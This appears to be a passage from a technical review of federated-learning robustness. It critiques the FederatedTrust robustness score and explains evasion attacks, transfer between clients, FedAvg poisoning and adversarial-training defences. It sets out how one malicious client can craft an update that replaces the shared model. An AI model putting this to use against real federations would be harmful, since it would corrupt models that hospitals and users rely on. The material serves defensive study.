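| None | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Perfect CLEVER metric | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Personalisation switched on | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| A million clients | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Under the calculation that matches the published scores, switching on personalisation raises the robustness score by more than a perfect CLEVER metric would. Improving a network's CLEVER result means making it withstand much larger changes to its inputs, which is difficult and usually reduces accuracy, whereas personalisation needs only a standard technique and an entry in the FactSheet. Averaging by notion is more sensible here because a perfect CLEVER metric then raises the score by more than personalisation does,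 but recruiting a million clients still raises it by almost as much as a perfect CLEVER metric.

Giving a federation a higher score for its size is particularly hard to justify. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues reason that a larger federation is more reliable if its network and clients are stable, but they concede that the number of clients should be considered together with the clients' reputation. The prototype measures only the number, so a service would gain points for robustness if it let an attacker register hundreds of thousands of fake phones.

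### The five experiments

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues ran three experiments on FEMNIST and two on N-BaIoT, a dataset of normal and malicious network traffic from nine internet-connected devices. An asterisk marks a value worked out from the published robustness score, on the assumption that it is the plain average of the four metrics and that personalisation scored 0:

| Experiment | Dataset | Clients | CLEVER metric | Accuracy | Client-count metric | Robustness |
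|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FEMNIST | 10 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0* | 0.36 |
| 2 | FEMNIST | 50 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | FEMNIST | 100 | 0.05 | 0.95* | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 4 | N-BaIoT | 9 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.2* | 0.31 |
| 5 | N-BaIoT | 9 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.2* | 0.36 |

The client-count values are inconsistent. On the published scale, the value for 100 clients should be 0.2, not 0.4, and the value for nine clients should not be higher than the value for ten. These errors matter because the robustness scores differ by at most 0.05, and one step on the client-count scale changes a score by that much.

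All five robustness scores lie between 0.31 and 0.36, but CLEVER, the only metric related to attacks, varies almost tenfold. CLEVER fell from 0.48 in Experiment 1 to 0.05 in Experiment 3, while the robustness score fell only from 0.36 to 0.35. The robustness score rose between Experiments 2 and 3 because the credit for having more clients outweighed the fall in CLEVER. An operator who looked only at the robustness score would miss the drop in CLEVER.

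The study suggests that CLEVER fell because more clients and rounds give attackers more opportunities to insert backdoors or collude. That can't be the explanation, since no attackers took part in the experiments. Besides, CLEVER measures how the finished model responds to small changes in its inputs, not how many people could have tampered with its training.

The experiments can't isolate the cause because several settings changed at once. Experiment 1 ran for 5 rounds with 50% of the clients in each, Experiment 2 for 25 rounds with 60%, and Experiment 3 for 50 rounds with 40%. Experiments 2 and 3 also used differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person or client. The privacy limit is stricter when a parameter called epsilon is smaller, and epsilon was 20 in Experiment 2 and 6 in Experiment 3.

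The same problem affects the comparison between Experiments 4 and 5, in which CLEVER rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Experiment 5 replaced FedAvg's average with a median, added differential privacy with an epsilon of 4, balanced the normal and malicious examples on each client, selected 90% of clients per round instead of 70%, and used a larger network. Any of these changes might have raised CLEVER. The total trust score rose from 0.57 to 0.68, mostly because the privacy and fairness scores improved.

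### The two plans that scored low

In the example from Feng and colleagues, a consulting company has to choose between two federated training plans, one from its Johannesburg office and one from its Zurich office. Both would train the same small convolutional network on FEMNIST with FedAvg and differential privacy at an epsilon of 10. They differ mainly in size. The longer preprint by Feng and colleagues also gives the notion scores behind each robustness score:

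| | Plan A (Johannesburg) | Plan B (Zurich) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of clients selected per round | 30% | 60% |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 10 |
| Local training rounds within each round | 100 | 10 |
| Resilience to attacks | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Algorithm-level robustness | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Client reliability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| **Robustness score** | **0.33** | **0.30** |

Here the robustness scores do match an average by notion, to within rounding. Plan A has the higher robustness score, so an operator choosing by that score would have picked it, even though Plan B does better on resilience to attacks. Of the three notions, only resilience to attacks corresponds to robustness as resistance to attack.

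Plan B's score of 0.00 for algorithm-level robustness is suspicious, because it implies that the model got almost nothing right. Experiment 1 of the FederatedTrust study also used ten clients, FEMNIST and a small convolutional network, and it reached an accuracy of 0.96 in only five rounds. Differential privacy is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because Experiment 2 used it and still reached 0.93. A failed training run or a recording error seems more likely. An accuracy of 0.96 without personalisation would have given Plan B 0.48 on this notion and raised its robustness score from 0.30 to 0.46, well ahead of Plan A.

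The CLEVER and accuracy results for Plan A must come from a smaller training run than the one in the table. Zumtaugwald's thesis contains the same case study with the same robustness scores. According to the thesis, the extended tool lets users enter settings by hand to find out what a federation would score without running it. Zumtaugwald entered Plan A's number of clients and rounds this way to avoid the time and energy of such a long run. The thesis gives both numbers as 10e6, while the later paper gives 1,000.

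The explanations for the low scores also differ. Feng and colleagues write that the two plans scored low because they were "not optimized for resisting attacks", while Zumtaugwald attributes the scores to the model's low performance. Zumtaugwald's explanation is better for Plan B, whose zero for algorithm-level robustness lowered its score more than anything else did. Feng and colleagues are right that neither plan was optimized for resisting attacks, since both used FedAvg with no defence against malicious clients. But they did not score a defended version of either plan, so their explanation of the scores is untested.

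A low robustness score also has little effect on the total. Feng and colleagues added a seventh pillar, sustainability, and gave all seven equal weight. Plan A's total was 0.53, and it would have been 0.48 with a robustness score of zero or 0.63 with a perfect one. The company in the example chose Plan B, which had a total of 0.65, because of its advantage in sustainability.

### What the prototype leaves out

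The score's most important omission is a measure of poisoning defences. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues leave it out partly because FederatedScope does not record whether a federation uses such a defence, which is a practical limit of the software. They also say that the certified-robustness metric can serve as a check on resistance to poisoning. This is mistaken, at least for CLEVER, which estimates how much an attacker must change an input to a finished model. A hospital that sends poisoned updates doesn't need to change any inputs. A backdoor trigger can also lie well outside the region that CLEVER covers.

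The prototype also leaves out tests with real attacks, on the grounds that there are too many possible attacks and that certified robustness could partly cover the same ground. The proposal itself describes one test that would have been useful. In a model-replacement attack, one of $N$ equally weighted clients wants to replace the shared model $w_t$ with a model of its own, $w_{\text{atk}}$. If the other clients' updates roughly cancel out, the attacker can send

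$$N\,(w_{\text{atk}}-w_t)+w_t$$

When the server averages the $N$ models, the factor $N$ cancels and the shared model becomes $w_{\text{atk}}$. Running this attack and measuring how often the backdoor works would reveal a weakness that none of the four metrics can detect.

Suppose ten hospitals train a tumour classifier with FedAvg. Its CLEVER metric is 0.2 and its accuracy is 0.92. It scores 0 for personalisation, because it uses none, and 0 for its number of clients. The robustness score is the average of these four metrics, 0.28. One hospital then plants the white-square backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary scans stays at 0.92, so the robustness score would probably stay at about 0.28.

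The hospitals might then adopt a defence that stops the backdoor but lowers accuracy to 0.88. If the CLEVER metric doesn't change, the robustness score falls to 0.27, even though the model is now harder to attack. Untargeted poisoning is the exception because it lowers accuracy and therefore the score, but only after the damage has occurred.

FederatedTrust gives credit for one change that can limit malicious clients, but under its federation pillar rather than robustness. In Experiment 5, switching from averaging to a median raised the federation score slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. That pillar rates aggregation rules using performance benchmarks, which give FedAvg 0.8493 and a personalised method called pFedMe 0.8765, so the increase does not measure how well a median resists attack.

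Finally, the calculation relies on honest reporting. The original study assumes that the server is honest. Zumtaugwald and Feng and colleagues also assume that clients report their metrics truthfully and do not interfere with training. This rules out malicious clients, so the score can't show how the federation would cope with them. A client that sends false updates could also send false accuracy figures. One dishonest hospital in ten would have a small effect on an average, but an attacker with many fake clients could hide much of the damage done by untargeted poisoning.

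Zumtaugwald found that the first released version of FederatedTrust lacked the file that computes CLEVER, which had to be copied from another of the developer's repositories. Before relying on a robustness score, an operator should check that the installed version calculates all four metrics, and look at each one separately. CLEVER is the most relevant to evasion, but none of the four can replace a poisoning or backdoor test.

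### Other scoring schemes

Other schemes use "robustness" to mean quite different things. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues consider FedEval, an earlier benchmarking platform, the closest to their own work. FedEval measures accuracy, communication, training time, privacy and robustness. To test privacy, it runs two attacks that try to recover data from the clients' updates, the kind of direct test that FederatedTrust's robustness pillar lacks. For robustness, however, it measures only how well the model performs when clients hold different kinds of data, so a federation could do very well on that test and still have no protection against a single malicious client.

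*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) scores each client instead of the whole federation. It argues that existing methods judge a client's contribution almost entirely by its effect on accuracy or error, and that its effect on the model's trustworthiness matters at least as much. Scoring each client could help the ten hospitals, because a single score for the federation doesn't show which member's data makes the model easier to fool.

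The 2026 scheme also measures how the model performs on adversarial inputs, which is more direct evidence about evasion than a CLEVER estimate. But a model that is more accurate in general also scores higher on this measure. FederatedTrust has the same problem more directly, since it counts accuracy itself as part of robustness.

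## Why an undefended model scores low

A low robustness score partly reflects how the score is calculated. FederatedTrust, for example, gives marks for the number of clients. But a model trained with FedAvg and no defences is also easy to attack. Ordinary training leaves most inputs a short distance from a wrong answer, though training on adversarial examples can increase that distance. Averaging also puts no limit on the size of a client's update, and limiting it requires a different aggregation rule. Differences between clients' data make harmful updates hard to recognise, and no aggregation rule can fully make up for that. CLEVER, the only attack-related metric in the score, measures only the distance between inputs and wrong answers.

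### Inputs close to a wrong answer

Ordinary training lowers the model's error on clean examples but doesn't check whether the model would give a slightly altered copy of an example the same label.

A very simple classifier shows how little alteration it can take. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and answers "tumour" if the total is positive. One image has a total of 1.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, so the total falls by

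$$3{,}072\times 0.02\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.93$$

and the answer changes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.03 or so. A model can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under attack. Deep networks are more complicated, but many small changes in the right directions can add up in them too.

Why would training give weight to such faint patterns? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

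$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but an attacker can make it unreliable with small changes to the input. In a chest scan, the outline of a large tumour might be robust, while a faint texture that is more common in tumour scans might not be, because an attacker can erase it with invisible changes. A model trained for accuracy learns to use both kinds of feature, because this training doesn't reward robustness.

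Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with deliberately mislabelled images:

1. They chose a target class at random for each training image.
2. They altered the image slightly, until an ordinary model assigned it to the target class.
3. They gave the altered image the target class as its label.
4. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary ones.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats labelled "ship" or "truck". Yet the new model classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the target class depended on the original class, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, but the model still reached 43.7%. The small alterations must have carried information about the classes, since the new model had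 nothing else to learn the correct answers from.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one trained model rather than non-robust features. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting parameters. If an altered image fools the original model but barely affects the other four, it has probably exploited a quirk. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary model had little effect on the other copies, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Non-robust features therefore seem to explain almost all successful attacks at the usual budget, at least for this network and dataset.

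Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set containing mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. They concluded that the vulnerability comes from the data as well as the training method. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their model kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for a model with adversarial training. Non-robust features had reappeared. Hospitals probably can't solve the problem by removing non-robust features from their scans once and then training as usual.

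*Feature Averaging* (2024) gives another reason to think the training method causes low robustness. It proves that when two-layer networks are trained on a simple classification task, gradient descent tends to average several distinct features, even though the data would allow the network to use each one separately. A small change to the input in the direction opposite to that average can then fool the network.

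Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the overlap does little harm. An attacker can slightly activate many features that each overlap a little with the target feature, until their combined interference changes the model's answer. Networks commonly have more features than dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which distinguishes 1,000 classes using a 512-dimensional representation.

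Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, increasing superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure. The two explanations may also be compatible, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features and suggests that this reduces superposition.

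*Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises another objection, from work in 2023, that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where every example has a label. This weakens the claim that they are general properties of the data, but the problem remains for hospitals training a classifier on labelled scans. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images contain these features too.

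None of these explanations depends on federated training. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, compared undefended models trained centrally with models trained by a federation of 100 clients, a tenth of whom took part in each round. The attacker knew the parameters:

| Dataset and network | Budget | Central: clean accuracy | Central: robust accuracy | Federated: clean accuracy | Federated: robust accuracy |
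|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8/255 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 92.3% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 8/255 | 82.4% | 0.4% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 60.6% | 15.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that federated models are more robust when clean accuracy is similar. The difference is substantial on ImageNet200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, but both kinds of model fail almost completely on CIFAR-10. The attack took only ten steps, so a more thorough one might lower the figures further.

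### Nearly identical copies

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that a malicious client knows far more about its victims' models than an outsider would, because aggregation makes the clients' models similar or even identical. If every hospital uses the final FedAvg model unchanged, an adversarial example that works at one hospital works at all of them.

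Xiong and colleagues tested their single-client attack in a case where the copies differ somewhat. They used FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises each client for moving its parameters far from the shared model. The attacker used four standard methods, each taking 100 steps within a budget of 8/255. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and the federations had 10 or 100 clients and trained for 400 rounds. The undefended models had these accuracies:

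| Dataset | Client data | VGG11: clean accuracy | WideResNet: clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 94.5% | 88.7% | under 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 87.0% | 75.6% | under 1% |
| SVHN | IID | 97.8% | 96.5% | under 1% |
| SVHN | Non-IID | 95.3% | 92.5% | under 1% |

Robust accuracy stayed below 1% for all four attack methods, even though clean accuracy ranged from about 76% to 98%.

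Xiong and colleagues also proved a theorem that links transfer to the similarity of the clients' data. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_V$ be the errors of the attacker's and the victim's models on the same adversarial example. If the two errors are close, an example that badly fools the attacker's model will badly fool the victim's too. The proof has three steps:

1. The two errors can't differ by more than a constant, $\iota$, times the distance between the two models' parameters.
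2. Both clients start each round from the same shared model, so that distance begins at zero.
3. Each local training step can push the models apart by an amount that depends on how much the clients' class proportions differ. Later steps can enlarge the gap that earlier ones created.

After $m$ local steps, this gives

$$|\ell_A-\ell_V|\;\le\;\iota\,\eta\,D\sum_{l=0}^{m-1}b^{\,l}\,G_l,\qquad D=\sum_{c}|p_A(c)-p_V(c)|$$

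Here $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the two clients' data, $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $G_l$ is the largest gradient of the attacker's model at an earlier step, and $b$ is the factor by which a step can enlarge an existing gap. (The published theorem adds the sum where the proof multiplies by it. It also leaves out the absolute values in $D$, without which the differences would always cancel to zero.)

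If 70% of one hospital's scans show tumours and 60% of another's do, then $D=0.1+0.1=0.2$. If the second hospital's share is 20%, then $D=0.5+0.5=1$, and the limit on the difference between the errors is five times as large. A stronger FedProx penalty makes $b$ smaller, which keeps the copies closer together. Measures that help a federation cope with skewed data may therefore also help adversarial examples spread.

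The theorem considers only the proportions of the classes and assumes that each class looks the same at every client. Two hospitals with identical proportions but different scanners would have $D=0$, yet their models would still differ. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the gap between the errors, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. In the experiments, the gap tended to grow with $D$, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, but the non-IID rows of the table show that this gave little protection.

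An app may also encrypt the model so that the phone's owner can't read the parameters. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who faces this restriction, behaves honestly during training, and later uses the malicious clients' data to train a substitute model. They measured the transfer rate, which is the share of attack images fooling the substitute that also fool the federated model, counting only images that both models classified correctly before the attack. In a federation of ten clients, the data of one malicious client gave a transfer rate above 60%. With 100 clients and a stronger attack, the data of three gave a rate above 80%. Checking updates for harmful content can't stop this attacker, because all of its updates are honest.

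### One client can outweigh nine

Poisoning exploits a weakness in the arithmetic of FedAvg. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and nine honest ones send these updates to one parameter:

$$0.8,\;0.9,\;0.9,\;1.0,\;1.0,\;1.0,\;1.1,\;1.1,\;1.2$$

Their sum is 9.0 and their mean is 1.0. The tenth client is malicious and sends −41. The server calculates

$$\frac{9.0-41}{10}=-3.2$$

so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, more than three times as far as the honest clients would have moved it in the right one. The attacker could have been much less conspicuous. An update of −9 would have cancelled all progress on this parameter, and −11 would have reversed it slightly.

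Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this weakness affects every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up. Let the weights be $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ and the updates $V_1,\dots,V_n$. If client $n$ is malicious and wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_iV_i\right)$$

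The honest updates cancel out and only $U$ remains. In the example each weight is 0.1 and the attacker wants −3.2, so it sends (−3.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = −41. The same formula works for all the parameters at once, so one client can choose the entire new model.

Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which client that is.

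The attacker must know the sum of the honest updates to hit its target exactly, but a rough estimate is usually good enough. If the honest updates had added up to 8.5 rather than 9.0, the same −41 would have produced −3.25 instead of −3.2. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model needs even less precision.

### Honest updates that disagree

In the ten-client example, −41 is easy to spot because the honest updates all lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If the server rejected anything outside that range, the most harmful update the attacker could get accepted would be 0.8, which would lower the mean only from 1.0 to 0.98.

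Real clients with non-IID data disagree much more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that skewed labels, different kinds of users and very small local datasets give clients different objectives, so their updates point in different directions. Suppose the nine honest updates are

$$-2,\;-1,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;1,\;2,\;3,\;4$$

The honest clients' mean is still 1.0, but the attacker can now send −2 without looking unusual, because one honest client sent the same value. This lowers the overall mean to 0.7, a shift 15 times as large as before. A server that rejected every update of −2 would also reject the honest client's.

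A cleverer rule can reduce the damage but can't always remove it. Suppose each of ten hospitals reports the best value of one parameter for its own patients. Nine report 0 and one reports 9. There are two possible explanations:

- The hospital that reported 9 is malicious. The best value for the nine honest hospitals is then 0.
- The hospital that reported 9 is an honest cancer centre with unusual patients, and one of those that reported 0 is malicious. The honest reports are then eight 0s and one 9, with a mean of 1.

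The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. More rounds or computing power won't help, because the reports don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

The same argument works for $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, as long as they are a minority. If $G^2$ is the variance of the honest clients' best values, no rule can guarantee a squared error below

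$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot G^2$$

In the cancer-centre case, $G^2$ is 8, so the limit is 8/32 = 0.25, or $0.5^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues, and later Allouah and colleagues, proved similar lower limits for federated training in general, where $G^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

The formula shows why small federations with skewed data are so hard to protect. With one malicious hospital in ten, the unavoidable squared error can reach about 3% of $G^2$, and with two it can reach about 8%. With 0.1% of a million phones malicious, it is only about 0.025% of $G^2$. If all the honest clients had the same best value, $G^2$ would be zero and so would this error. A federation can reduce it by keeping attackers out or by making the honest clients' objectives more alike.

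Skewed data can hinder evasion, however. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less well when the clients' data differed more.

### Did more clients make the model easier to fool?

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues blamed the fall in CLEVER scores across their first three experiments on greater opportunities for poisoning, although nobody poisoned those models. More clients or more rounds might still have made the trained model more sensitive to small changes in its inputs for some other reason.

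The evidence gives little support to this idea. CLEVER differed greatly between the two experiments on network traffic, which had the same number of clients, so something else must affect it. Li and colleagues found that attacks from a centrally trained substitute transferred less well when the federation had more clients or averaged more of them per round. Transfer is not the same as distance to a wrong answer, but this result is some evidence against the idea. Longer training had no consistent effect. In Li and colleagues' comparison of undefended CIFAR-10 models stopped early with fully trained ones, robust accuracy rose slightly for some and fell slightly for others.

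Differential privacy is a more plausible cause. The CLEVER score fell when Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues added differential privacy, and fell again when they made it stricter. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), this slows training and makes decision boundaries less smooth, which tends to make models less robust. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) found in experiments that robustness could fall as the noise increased, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a theorem.

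Other results suggest the opposite. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports that models trained with differential privacy can be as robust as ordinary ones, and sometimes more so. In the network traffic experiments, CLEVER scores rose when Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues introduced differential privacy, which they describe there as adding noise to the training data. Training on noisy inputs might make a network less sensitive to small changes, whereas noise in the gradients would not. But several other settings also changed, so the noise may not explain the rise.

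Differential privacy is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the fall in CLEVER. Repeating the first experiment with the privacy settings of the second and third would test this with fairly little compute. A second set of runs could leave differential privacy off and change only the number of clients. Each setting would need several runs with different random starting parameters, since a single run isn't enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

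## Training clients on adversarial examples

Adversarial training slightly alters training images to make the model misclassify them, then trains it to label the altered images correctly, a step that ordinary training lacks. It is the main defence against evasion, and it should raise CLEVER scores more than any defence against poisoning would, because it increases how much an image must be altered before the model misclassifies it. In federated learning, the clients have to do this training because only they hold the images.

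### What each client does

Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, for centralised training. With FedAvg's weights, the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\;\max_{|\delta|\le b}\;\ell(w;\,x_{k,i}+\delta,\,y_{k,i})\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that all the clients hold together. The inner maximum is the evasion attacker's problem, to find the change within the budget $b$ that raises the error most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the altered images.

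Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the client approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(t)}+a\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(w;\,x^{(t)},\,y)\big)\right)$$

The sign determines whether the client raises or lowers each pixel value, $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ resets any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so $\Pi$ resets it to 128.

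Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were the first to study this kind of training in a federation. In their procedure, each selected client:

1. downloads the shared model as usual;
2. takes a batch of its own images and runs PGD on a chosen share of them, using its current copy of the model;
3. takes one training step on the mixture of altered and unaltered images;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining batches, with new adversarial examples each time because the model has changed;
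5. uploads its update as in ordinary FedAvg.

The server's work stays the same, and the adversarial examples never leave the client.

### The first results

Zizzo and colleagues began with an idealised federation of 51 clients that held equal amounts of data and all took part in every round. Half of each batch was adversarial. The budgets below are fractions of the full brightness range:

| Dataset | Budget | Central: clean accuracy | Central: robust accuracy | Federated: clean accuracy | Federated: robust accuracy |
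|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 92.8% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 89.3% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 38.6% | 70.3% | 35.6% |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by 11 points on Fashion-MNIST, but by only 2 or 3 on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, even the centralised model misclassified more than 60% of the attacked images, so most of the weakness there does not come from federated learning.

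A more realistic test, which divided FEMNIST among 3,500 users and trained three of them in each round, was much harder. When half or all of each batch was adversarial, training was unstable and never converged. Zizzo and colleagues got training to work by making only 10% of each batch adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300. Robust accuracy reached 33.7%, compared with zero for plain FedAvg, while clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Centralised adversarial training reached 37.2% robust and 82.1% clean accuracy.

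The 33.7% is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. When the researchers ran a longer attack from 40 random starting points, robust accuracy on this dataset fell by 10 to 20%, and they could not explain why. They also found the 200-round schedule by trial and error, which they acknowledge many federations can't do because nobody has ready access to the data.

The same figures suggest how adversarial training would affect FederatedTrust's robustness score. The average that matches the published scores weights accuracy and CLEVER equally, so a loss of 0.10 in accuracy cancels a gain of 0.10 in the CLEVER metric. On FederatedTrust's scale, that gain requires an extra distance of about 0.4. If the distance is Euclidean, this is equivalent to changing every pixel of a FEMNIST image by roughly 4/255. Zizzo and colleagues trained with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, or about 76/255, so the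 CLEVER metric would probably rise more than enough to offset the lost accuracy. An operator should still confirm any rise with a real attack, because training on weak adversarial examples can produce gradient masking, which also raises CLEVER.

### The cost, and clients that can't afford it

Adversarial training increases a client's computation but not the size of its upload. Each PGD step takes one gradient computation, and the training step takes another, so a batch with ten PGD steps takes about eleven, compared with one in ordinary training. A client with 500 images, batches of 50 and five passes over its data would do 550 gradient computations per round instead of 50. If only half of each batch is adversarial, the factor falls to about six.

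A hospital with a modern graphics card can probably handle the extra computation that adversarial training requires, but a phone that has to finish while it is idle and plugged in may not. Slower training also means that more clients drop out. "Free" adversarial training reduces this computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the image and the model.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, proposed another, called FedRBN, in which only the stronger clients train adversarially and the weaker ones borrow part of the result. It relies on batch normalisation, a common type of network layer that rescales the values passing through it:

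$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon_0}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of those values, and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The layer also has a trainable scale and offset, omitted here.) Adversarial images produce a different mean and variance inside the network from clean ones, even when they look the same to a person. FedRBN therefore keeps two sets of statistics, and works as follows:

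1. Strong clients train on clean and adversarial images and measure both sets.
2. Weak clients train on clean images only, so they can measure only the clean set.
3. For each weak client, the server estimates the missing set by averaging the strong clients' adversarial statistics. Strong clients whose clean statistics resemble the weak client's get more weight.
4. The weak client freezes the borrowed statistics and trains on its clean images through both sets, which roughly doubles its work.
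5. After training, it uses the borrowed set to classify new images.

Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on digits from five sources, including handwriting and house numbers, divided among 50 clients. PGD used seven steps and a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 62.0% when every client trained adversarially and 55.8% when only 20% did, which took about 40% as much computation. With plain averaging, the same change reduced robust accuracy from 58.3% to 42.6%. FedRBN also beat free adversarial training on all clients when total computation was similar, with robust accuracy of 56.1% against 47.1% and clean accuracy of 86.2% against 63.6%.

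The method worked less well on larger and more varied images, where robust accuracy fell from 35.7% to 28.1% when only 20% of clients trained adversarially. It also makes weaker clients rely on statistics that the server passes on from strong clients, and a malicious strong client could send false ones.

### Why skewed data makes it harder

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and each client has only its own. Differences between clients' data are also a problem. In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) observed that robust accuracy fell late in training in a non-IID federation, but not in centralised adversarial training. They attribute the fall to how clients make their adversarial examples. Each client attacks its own copy of the model, which its data have already biased, so the examples inherit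 that bias and training on them pushes the copies further apart.

The measured distance between the clients' models and the average model grew as the training attack became stronger. When data is skewed across clients, the stronger examples that should make each model more robust therefore also make the models harder to average.

In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) conjecture that adversarial examples take longer to learn than clean ones, and that a client with few examples of a class therefore has even more trouble with the adversarial versions. This fits their results on a randomly chosen client, where both clean and robust accuracy were lower for rare classes than for common ones.

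### Three remedies

**CalFAT** corrects for skewed labels on each client. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, start from the fact that a model trained mostly on tumour scans learns to favour "tumour" whenever a scan is ambiguous. Their method adds the logarithm of each class's share of the client's data to the model's score for that class during training:

$$\ell=-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}_y\big(f(\tilde{x})+\log\pi_k\big)$$

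In this formula, $f(\tilde{x})$ is the list of class scores for the adversarial example, $\pi_k$ is the list of class shares at client $k$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose 90% of one hospital's scans show tumours, and a particular scan looks equally typical of both classes. Ordinary training would teach the model to score "tumour" about 2.2 higher than "clear" for that scan, since log 0.9 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.2. With CalFAT the added term supplies that 2.2, so the model itself can score the two classes equally. At a hospital with 10% tumours, ordinary training would teach the model to score "clear" 2.2 higher, but CalFAT again leads to equal scores, which makes the two models easier to average. Chen and colleagues prove that as the clients' data grow, their models converge to the same parameters, provided that each class looks the same at every client, which would not be true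 if the hospitals used different scanners.

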